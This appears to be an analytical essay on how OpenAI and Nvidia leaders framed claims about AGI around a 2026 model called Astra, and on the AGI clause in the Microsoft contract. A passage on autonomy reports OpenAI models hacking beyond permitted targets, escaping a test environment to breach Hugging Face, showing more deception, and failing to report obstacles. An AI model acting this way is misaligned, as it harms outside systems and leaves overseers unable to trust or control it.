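Brockman still placed AGI in the future that spring. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that they were "going to go to AGI". In April he reportedly said that AGI has a formal definition but that everyone has their own intuitions about it, and that it was 70 to 80 per cent achieved. The figure probably expressed how far along he felt the company was. He can't have meant a share of economically valuable work, because 70 per cent is already "most" of that work and would count as AGI under the charter.

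*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on April 26, 2026, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity and promises to put "truly general AI" in many people's hands. It uses the term AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the 2018 charter, and never defines it. The German technology site heise online summed up the change as "less AGI" in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But the new document didn't repeal the charter, and readers still need the 2018 wording to understand what the mission is about.

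Altman's statements about AGI kept changing. In July he said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to Long Yue's (龙玥) Chinese account of the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. A few days before the Astra launch, he told another podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

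These statements are hard to fit to any single definition of AGI. If AGI may have whooshed by in 2025, it is strange for it to be only very close in July 2026, unless Altman meant different things by the term at different times.

### The Astra briefing

When OpenAI released Astra, Brockman told reporters in a briefing that, on AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). The Next Web reported that he also said he would leave readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios and several other outlets used in their headlines. OpenAI didn't claim in writing to have reached AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "a new generation of intelligence" and lists dozens of test results.

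A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman, referring to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", having already described it as a "gray, fuzzy thing". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler takes these quotations from a report in The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which Altman had nearly said himself.

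The briefing supported "highly autonomous" better than it did the charter's other phrases. Brockman's main evidence was computer use, Astra's ability to work an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse without a special connection to each program. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted such an agent since its earliest days. Brockman said he felt that the company had now built the first one that works, a claim about acting in the world that people can check.

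The evidence for the rest of the definition was weaker. OpenAI compared Astra with people on particular tasks, such as a job search that took it under three minutes and would take a person five hours, but one job search covers very little of the economy. Brockman also replaced "economically valuable work" with the broader idea that people can use these models to "accelerate the economy", which is also true of a good spreadsheet program.

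Brockman gave a fuller account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that "it's almost this blurry thing". OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but none came. He praised Turing's test, but his own question about AGI was whether a system "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", one that can learn and adapt to its user. That standard depends on the listener's expectations, which is roughly the kind of standard Turing had rejected.

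Calling Astra the first AGI also requires a standard that Astra meets and its rivals don't. The usual tests of general intelligence don't provide one. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 60.9 for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If 61.2 made a system AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would qualify too. Brockman's case for Astra therefore has to rest on what it can do by itself.

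### How much could Astra do by itself?

Three of the results that OpenAI published bear directly on computer use and work.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline version | Operate a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with several steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

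On AutomationBench, Astra scored much higher than the model it replaced and also beat Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 31.4 per cent. On OSWorld 2.0, it took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

The scores are harder to judge against the charter definition, which requires AGI to "outperform humans". The OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. OpenAI compared Astra with other models on these three tests and gave no human scores, so a score of 41.4 per cent could be far below an office worker's or above it. Performance on a 40-minute task also reveals little about how Astra would do in a job that someone holds for years.

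OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, comes closer. It covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials gave no GDPval score for Astra, and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, found none in the system card, the longer document on the model's testing and risks. The article concedes that GDPval tests single tasks, not whole jobs, so even a very high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI. The missing score doesn't show that Astra did badly, but Brockman made his claim without the most relevant number OpenAI could have offered.

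The launch post also describes Astra as working under supervision, filling routine gaps with sensible assumptions but waiting for the user on consequential decisions. Franzen reports that Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, expected people to delegate more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". Brockman told Stratechery that human oversight and control must last for ever. This is consistent with the charter, because a system can choose its own steps toward a goal that a person sets. But OpenAI would have to specify how much independence "highly autonomous" requires, since it apparently doesn't want the maximum.

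OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. These results are easy to misread because they measure restraint, and a model that breaks into somebody else's system to finish a job is acting quite independently. OpenAI models had actually done this in July 2026, when they escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach showed that the models could act without instructions, and OpenAI's difficulty was getting them to do so while staying within permitted limits.

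The same difficulty arose with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in September 2026, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. A worker who doesn't report such obstacles is much harder to leave unsupervised than one who does.

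### Did OpenAI loosen its account because autonomy was too hard?

OpenAI's leaders changed how they talked about AGI outside the charter, but the charter's definition stayed the same, so the claim needs rewording before anyone can test it. If they did so because autonomy was hard to achieve, the evidence should show them moving away from the charter's wording when progress on autonomy was poor, and not mentioning autonomy when they finally claimed success.

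The second definition, from 2024 or earlier, fits the first prediction. Chatbots of that time mostly answered questions, and "generally smarter than humans" does not require a system to act on its own. But OpenAI kept the charter definition in force at the same time, and a company that wanted an easier definition to meet could have chosen something less demanding than being smarter than humans.

Later events fit less well with the idea that OpenAI had given up on autonomy, because its language about AGI became vaguest just as its systems were becoming more autonomous. Altman called the term less useful while he was describing AGI as getting closer, and he called it sloppy in the same month that he said OpenAI knew how to build it. Astra then scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on AutomationBench, and Brockman made computer use the focus of the launch.

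A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Astra may have been autonomous enough to impress Brockman but still well short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work without close supervision. The charter definition would have required evidence that OpenAI didn't publish and may not have had, while Brockman could give a personal judgement without any. This would explain why the looser account was useful in September 2026, but not why Altman began to complain about the term nearly two years earlier.

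Brockman's explanation to reporters, according to Forlini, was that AGI arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. That account fits the record from 2024 onwards much better than a single moment does. It also matches Altman's remark that you could find people to call each of the five levels AGI, and Toner's point about jagged systems. But piecemeal progress is a reason to report several results separately, and it doesn't oblige anyone to stop measuring. OpenAI already had GDPval to measure the part most central to its charter.

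The contract with Microsoft could explain the timing of Brockman's claim. On April 27, 2026, the two companies agreed that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would no longer depend on its technological progress. Tech Trenches counts 129 days from that agreement to "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman brought up the contract when a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, so he evidently saw a connection. Before the agreement, announcing AGI might have started an expensive dispute. But Altman made his remark about AGI whooshing by while the old terms were in force, so the contract can't have kept everyone quiet. The change in terms also can't explain why he had called AGI a sloppy term fifteen months earlier.

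Publicity may also explain the claim. OpenAI had a product to sell and was planning a stock market flotation, and the phrase "AGI era" produced headlines that a 72.6 per cent score on OSWorld 2.0 would not have. By making the claim in a briefing and leaving it out of the launch post, the company got the headlines without a written claim that customers or investors could later hold against it. But if this was a plan, Altman undermined it. He had called AGI not super useful when CNBC asked about GPT-5, and he disparaged it again within days of the Astra launch. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, was also more cautious than Brockman. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, his essay on the launch makes clear that the company hasn't reached AGI yet. Altman, Brockman and Pachocki may simply disagree.

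OpenAI's leaders probably lost patience with a yes-or-no definition mainly because progress was piecemeal. The new contract and the launch better explain why one of them said yes in September 2026. Autonomy is relevant mainly because Astra had visibly improved on that part of the definition, though OpenAI had not shown that Astra met it.

All of this is inference from public statements. They show who said what and when, and what the company stood to gain, but a sincere change of mind and a calculated one would produce much the same interviews. Internal messages about how to present Astra or drafts of Brockman's remarks would be better evidence. It would help even more to know whether OpenAI ran GDPval on Astra before the briefing. If it did and the score was poor, leaving it out looks like concealment, but if it never ran the test, its president announced AGI without checking the closest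 measure the company had to its own definition.

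## AGI as a clause in the Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition dated from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested $1 billion in the company. The companies revised the terms in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, and eventually removed the term "AGI" from the deal without agreeing on a public test for it.

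### 2019: OpenAI's board as judge

When OpenAI (2019) announced the investment, it said it needed money for computing but did not want to build a product, because that would change its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Data Center Dynamics describes the pre-AGI limit as a nod to OpenAI's founding vision of a path to AGI that big technology companies did not control. OpenAI did not have to license everything short of AGI either; Brockman told Fortune (2019) that it had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

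The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The 36-page contract instead defined AGI in the charter's words, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract therefore required autonomy, which the announcement didn't mention. It became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

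By 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that its nonprofit board would decide whether a system was AGI. Any system the board judged to be AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to the page, which VentureBeat quoted that autumn. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology. Three of the six directors were OpenAI's own leaders, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three included Helen Toner.

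This looks like a company judging its own case, though it could be defended. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology start-ups, told VentureBeat that the board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission and that most board members were meant to hold no shares. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so technical but saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's purpose.

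Microsoft's licence would have stayed the same unless OpenAI was found to have reached AGI, in which case Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's best system. But OpenAI also had a reason to delay such a finding, because it still needed Microsoft's money. Altman told the Financial Times in 2023 that he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, since there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI".

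Microsoft accepted the arrangement because it seemed to cost nothing. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The expected loss grew as OpenAI's models improved. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, but a 30 per cent chance is an expected loss of $15 billion. The clause's vagueness added to Microsoft's risk because OpenAI would interpret it.

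Microsoft, which had the most to lose if OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been reached, gained some informal influence over who sat on that board. After the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to two candidates for new seats and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. GeekWire reported this from his testimony in the Musk trial, where he said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views. He had no vote, and he said the board could have ignored him.

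### 2023: $100 billion in profit

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly contained a much more concrete test. They did not publish it, but The Information reported the terms in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the key passage, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

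The maximum existed because those investors held capped equity, which limited their profit. Tying AGI to that limit meant Microsoft couldn't lose the technology until it could at least generate enough profit to pay Microsoft in full. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine had imagined the arrangement ending with OpenAI saying "bye" to its investors and writing them a cheque for their capped return.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion profit test as an addition to the requirement that the system outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, though people often repeat the story as if profit were the whole definition. If both conditions applied, a narrow system that was brilliant at selling advertisements would fail however much it earned. A system that could do nearly every job would also fail if competition pushed its price down to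 its running costs. The profit test could therefore only make it harder for a system to qualify as AGI, which suited Microsoft.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could still determine when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). But the $100 billion profit threshold gave Microsoft a way to challenge a premature announcement, because accountants can check whether a company has made that much. If the threshold meant profits already earned, OpenAI was years from meeting it, since it was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. However, the reported wording refers only to the *ability* to generate those profits. OpenAI could have argued that a new system would earn $100 billion over the next decade, and accountants could not have verified that claim.

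The number may not have been fixed either. GeekWire's trial report describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote showed an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025. Four such increases would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion. If the maximum in the AGI test rose in the same way, a system with unchanged abilities could have been profitable enough to count as AGI under one year's figure but not under a later one.

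Reports also conflict over how declaring AGI would have affected Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Information later reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 but that OpenAI's board could have cut it off. If the first version is right, the clause mattered much less than most coverage assumed.

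In November 2023, OpenAI still said on its website that the board would apply the charter definition. Anyone relying on VentureBeat's quotations from the site would not have known that a profit figure might be involved.

### October 2025: a panel without published criteria

The old arrangement became harder to maintain as OpenAI's leaders grew more confident about AGI. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Futurism, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it. Nadella had said in a February 2025 podcast that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to claim an AGI milestone for itself.

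OpenAI wanted to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and Microsoft backed the change as part of a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration. It could reject a premature one, but nobody could ask it to rule that OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it.

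A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI also carried smaller consequences than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI. It would lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. The revenue share was reportedly about 20 per cent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The table compares these terms with those that replaced them six months later.

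| | October 2025, before verified AGI | October 2025, after verified AGI | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes, through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive | Not exclusive, through 2032 | Not exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI must sell access to its models for developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Yes | No | No, but products launch there first |
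| Microsoft's access to research methods | Yes, until 2030 at the latest | No | Winding down |

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a finding that it had not. Microsoft had won the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay under a limit on computing power. A declaration would apparently have lifted that limit, which would have been a small benefit to Microsoft.

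An outside panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. It could also have considered whether a system was competent across many kinds of work, which the profit test ignored. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had named no members and published neither a definition nor any criteria. It argued that the same two companies were really making the decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Nadella did not even share a definition or a timeline when they discussed the deal on a joint podcast.

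Outsiders could have checked the profit test by comparing OpenAI's accounts with the $100 billion threshold, but profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as much as on the system. The panel could have examined the system directly, but without knowing the panel's criteria, outsiders couldn't have judged whether its verdict was careful or merely convenient. The companies could easily have combined a public standard with direct examination by publishing a list of tasks, a human comparison group and a pass mark, and leaving the panel to run the tests and decide doubtful cases. Perhaps they agreed on something like this in private.

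Any such rule would have fitted awkwardly with OpenAI's view of how AGI would arrive. In March 2025 the company wrote that it no longer expected a sudden moment and saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". A contract can handle gradual change, for example by reducing a payment each time a system passes another test, but under this one several rights would end on a single day.

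### February 2026: "unchanged"

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed, but they didn't describe either one.

It is hard to tell what had stayed the same. The reported profit test depended on the maximum that early investors could claim, and the October 2025 restructuring had abolished that maximum. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all shareholders now own ordinary stock, which rises with the company's value without a cap. The statement is consistent with the companies keeping $100 billion as a fixed sum, returning to the charter's wording alone, or writing something new in October. Eight years after the charter, investors and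 Microsoft's customers knew that a definition existed and that money depended on it, but they did not know what it was.

### April 2026: the clause goes

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and that these payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and its licence would no longer be exclusive.

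The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and the journalist Mary Jo Foley, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), also took the phrase to mean that the condition "until AGI" had gone. A person familiar with Microsoft's position confirmed this to the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," the person said, adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause".

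Nobody had reached AGI or settled what it meant when OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract. The immediate cause was a disagreement over Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach the existing contract. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action.

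The last column of the table shows the compromise. OpenAI got roughly the terms on exclusivity, cloud sales and research methods that a verified declaration of AGI would have given it, without having to convince a panel. Microsoft got the revenue terms it would have had if the panel had said no, at least until 2030. OpenAI also gained on revenue, because the published October terms had set no end to revenue sharing except AGI, and it might have gone on paying indefinitely if the panel had never said yes.

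The size of the cap is known only from press reports. GeekWire cites a report in The Information that puts it at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue if it paid Microsoft 20 per cent. The Financial Times was told that the cap was probably annual, but OpenAI's announcement describes it as a total. The newspaper also reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence *after* 2032, whereas the announcement says *through* 2032. OpenAI's wording is more reliable on both points because OpenAI is a party to the contract.

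### What a public claim of AGI cost before and after

Under the October terms, the panel would have reviewed any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft stood to lose perhaps a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, so it had a strong reason to contest the claim, and the panel might have rejected it in front of customers and investors. The published terms didn't say what form a declaration had to take, so lawyers could have argued over whether an executive telling reporters that AGI had arrived counted as one.

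After April, none of those payments or rights depended on the term AGI. Microsoft also held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so it would benefit if talk of AGI raised OpenAI's value. Microsoft would once have been the best-funded opponent of a claim that AGI had arrived, but it had little reason to object when Brockman said in September that he thought it had.

This makes Brockman's claim more believable in one respect. A year earlier, anyone could have said that OpenAI was claiming AGI to avoid paying Microsoft, but OpenAI no longer has that motive. However, the old terms would also have required OpenAI to show its evidence to people outside the company, which Brockman did not have to do.

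## Why some claims about AGI cannot be refuted

Three days after Brockman's briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Sceptics answered that it hadn't. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because Huang and some of the sceptics didn't say what they meant by AGI.

### What a claim has to rule out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must rule something out. One of his examples was the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory, which explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both acts equally well, it gives no reason to expect one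 rather than the other.

Popper had general theories in mind, but his requirement also applies to a claim about a single product, such as "Astra is AGI." Before the results come in, the speaker should be able to name a result that would make them withdraw the claim. Since AGI has no agreed test, the speaker has to supply one.

A claim that nobody can refute may still be true. Popper thought that untestable ideas could be valuable and that some became testable later.

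### Feelings, hindsight and other people's verdicts

At the Astra briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site. If he was reporting a feeling, he could be wrong only by misdescribing what he felt, so no failure of Astra's could refute him.

Brockman also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. He could make this forecast testable by saying who will look back and when. For example, a survey in September 2029 could ask 1,000 AI researchers in which year someone first built AGI, with "nobody has" among the answers. If fewer than half chose 2026, he would have been wrong. His own wording is too vague for such a test, so he can tell anyone who disagrees to wait, and if they still disagree in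 2029, he can ask them to wait longer.

His claim is hard to refute because he leaves the verdict to readers. That sounds modest, but it also means that a reader who decides that Astra isn't AGI hasn't contradicted him.

The same man has also made a claim that is much easier to test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes both his April estimate that AGI was 70 to 80 per cent achieved and his prediction that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. If AI still can't do a dozen ordinary office tasks by spring 2028, his prediction will have been wrong.

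### Jensen Huang's changing standard

Huang's case is more instructive because he started with a definite standard. In an interview released in March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested defining AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, recounts that Fridman asked whether this was five, ten or even twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

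Jensen Huang qualified his claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, making a simple app that a few billion people might use for 50 cents each before it went out of business. Two billion such payments would bring in $1 billion in revenue, which is different from the company being worth $1 billion. Huang called this scenario "not out of the question" but didn't name a company that had done it. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

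Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, takes that last remark as a sign that Huang knew AI still fell short of human abilities. This is a little unfair, since hardly any human could build Nvidia either. A better objection is that Fridman had set several conditions and Huang kept only the one about the company's price. An app that fails after a few months is not a successful company, and making such an app doesn't require doing Huang's job.

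Still, people could check Huang's March claim. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at D.A. Davidson, applied the same standard to Astra in September. He told Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) that until an agent, or one person with an AI model, builds a billion-dollar business, "it's a hypothetical".

On August 26, an analyst asked Huang how the arrival of AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's chips. Huang answered that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" (NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). But the qualifier "for many tasks" removes the generality that distinguishes AGI from a collection of narrow systems.

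Huang went on to call such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work, that AI companies were profiting from what their models produced, and that more computing power would bring more profit. If Huang had stopped there, he would have replaced an untestable claim with several that customers and accountants can check.

Eleven days later Huang announced that AGI had arrived. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang gave no definition of AGI, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out, and according to Roytburg he didn't mention the $1 billion company.

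Huang first posted that OpenAI had used 300,000 Nvidia chips to train Astra, then deleted that post and wrote in a new one that it had used more than 100,000. He could correct the number because there was a right answer. It is hard to think of a discovery about Astra that would have made him delete the claim that "AGI has arrived".

Each of these statements may have been sincere. But showing that Astra can't build a billion-dollar company would refute only what Huang said in March. Huang hasn't used this as a defense, though nothing he wrote in September would prevent him from doing so.

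Some people looked to the stock market to judge the claim. On the first day of trading after the post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that genuine AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall, because faster growth raises interest rates and higher rates make future profits worth less today. If AGI could push the shares either up or down, their price can't show whether it has arrived.

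Halperin prefers to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. If investors expected AI to add five points to growth, real rates should rise by about five. They have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but barely moved when Astra came out. The predicted rise might not happen, so this is a real test, but only of whether investors expect an economic boom. A machine could match people at every kind of thinking and still cost too much to change the economy.

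### A version that could fail

Huang could turn his September post into a claim that might fail by going back to Fridman's company and filling in the details. One version would be:

> Each of 100 Astra agents gets $100,000 to start a company. People may sign whatever the law requires a person to sign, but may not help in any other way. After three years, at least one company will be making a profit of $1 million a year, according to auditors Huang and his critics agreed on in advance.

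If all 100 companies miss the target, the claim is false. The money would total $10 million, about 15 minutes of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

The target is $1 million in profit, not a value of $1 billion, because failure has to tell people something. Suppose that one capable human founder in 1,000 would reach $1 billion with the same money. Then 100 agents exactly as good as those founders would probably all fail too, since the chance of that is

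$$0.999^{100}\approx 0.90.$$

Critics couldn't make much of the failure. Now suppose that one founder in 20 would reach $1 million in profit. The chance that 100 equally good agents all fail is only

$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.006,$$

so if they did all fail, the agents would almost certainly be worse than the founders. Both rates are invented, and someone would have to measure the real ones first. The calculation also assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently, which they won't if 100 copies of the same model all have the same idea for an app.

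Even if the agents passed, sceptics could reasonably say that running a small software business isn't general intelligence. As Kahn notes, most definitions of AGI are much broader than Fridman's.

### Marcus's objection to "corporate fiat"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and advisory firm Forrester, quotes both remarks.

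Marcus was right that Huang gave no definition. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang did. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and Huang promised in the same post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would soon come online. This incentive doesn't make his claim false, any more than Marcus's reputation for doubting these systems makes Marcus wrong.

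Whether AGI has arrived may not be a scientific question, because people have to choose which abilities count. Anyone who publishes a definition of AGI makes that choice, including Marcus, who helped write one. Huang's mistake was to announce a result without saying which abilities he had counted.

Forrester agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived, but it published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system could reach that stage without meeting Forrester's definition of AGI.

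The verdict has other problems. Forrester says that Astra barely meets the threshold for two of the three criteria, and that today's models do not reliably meet even the modest first-stage standard for collaboration. It also says that AGI came a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, though its own forecast was for 2026 to 2030. The conclusion is doubtful, but the firm wrote down its reasoning, so readers can point to the exact steps that seem wrong.

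### Denials

People who say that AGI has not arrived should also be able to say what would change their minds. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is "no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. But without a definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short. She may only have been declining to accept Brockman's claim, just as you can decline to believe that the number of stars is even without believing that it is odd. That position is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Astra is not AGI.

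Marcus gave a fuller argument earlier in 2026, in a paper with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* replies to an essay in *Nature* that said AI already had human-level intelligence, and argues that the right answer can come from the wrong process. It cites pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

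This argument could become impossible to refute, because if good behaviour never counts as evidence of intelligence, no achievement can count against it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by describing faulty behaviour, which anyone can test for in newer models. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but the models gave confident ratings where people held back because the evidence was thin.

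The article is vaguer about mathematics. It discounts AI proofs of several open problems on the grounds that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. Human mathematicians do a lot of that too, and the article doesn't say what kind of proof would count.

Halperin did better in one way, because he named his standard, a well-educated adult, and ran a test that could have counted against his claim. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The newer Astra was already out, and one chore done by an older model is weak evidence for his conclusion that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

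Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, denied the claim. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra can't. He was speaking figuratively and gave no stake, list of tasks or deadline, but anyone can check his prediction by looking for such a task.

Testing Astra can only prove Walsh right, because even if it completed 10,000 tasks that a child can do, he could ask for another. He could make his claim refutable by choosing 200 on-screen tasks that nine out of ten eight-year-olds can do, and agreeing to eat the hat if Astra does them all by the end of the year.

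Astra would probably fail Walsh's test, and a single failure is enough to refute the claim that it has matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. But that failure would barely affect a claim based on the charter definition, which covers only "most economically valuable work". People fail at trivial things too. Many adults who can run a company lose to an eight-year-old at a new video game, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

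A failure is more serious if it points to a wider gap. If Astra couldn't learn a card game from a child's explanation, it would probably also struggle to learn a job from a colleague. A failure limited to miscounting the fingers in a drawing would be less serious, because most employers would never notice it.

### The AI effect

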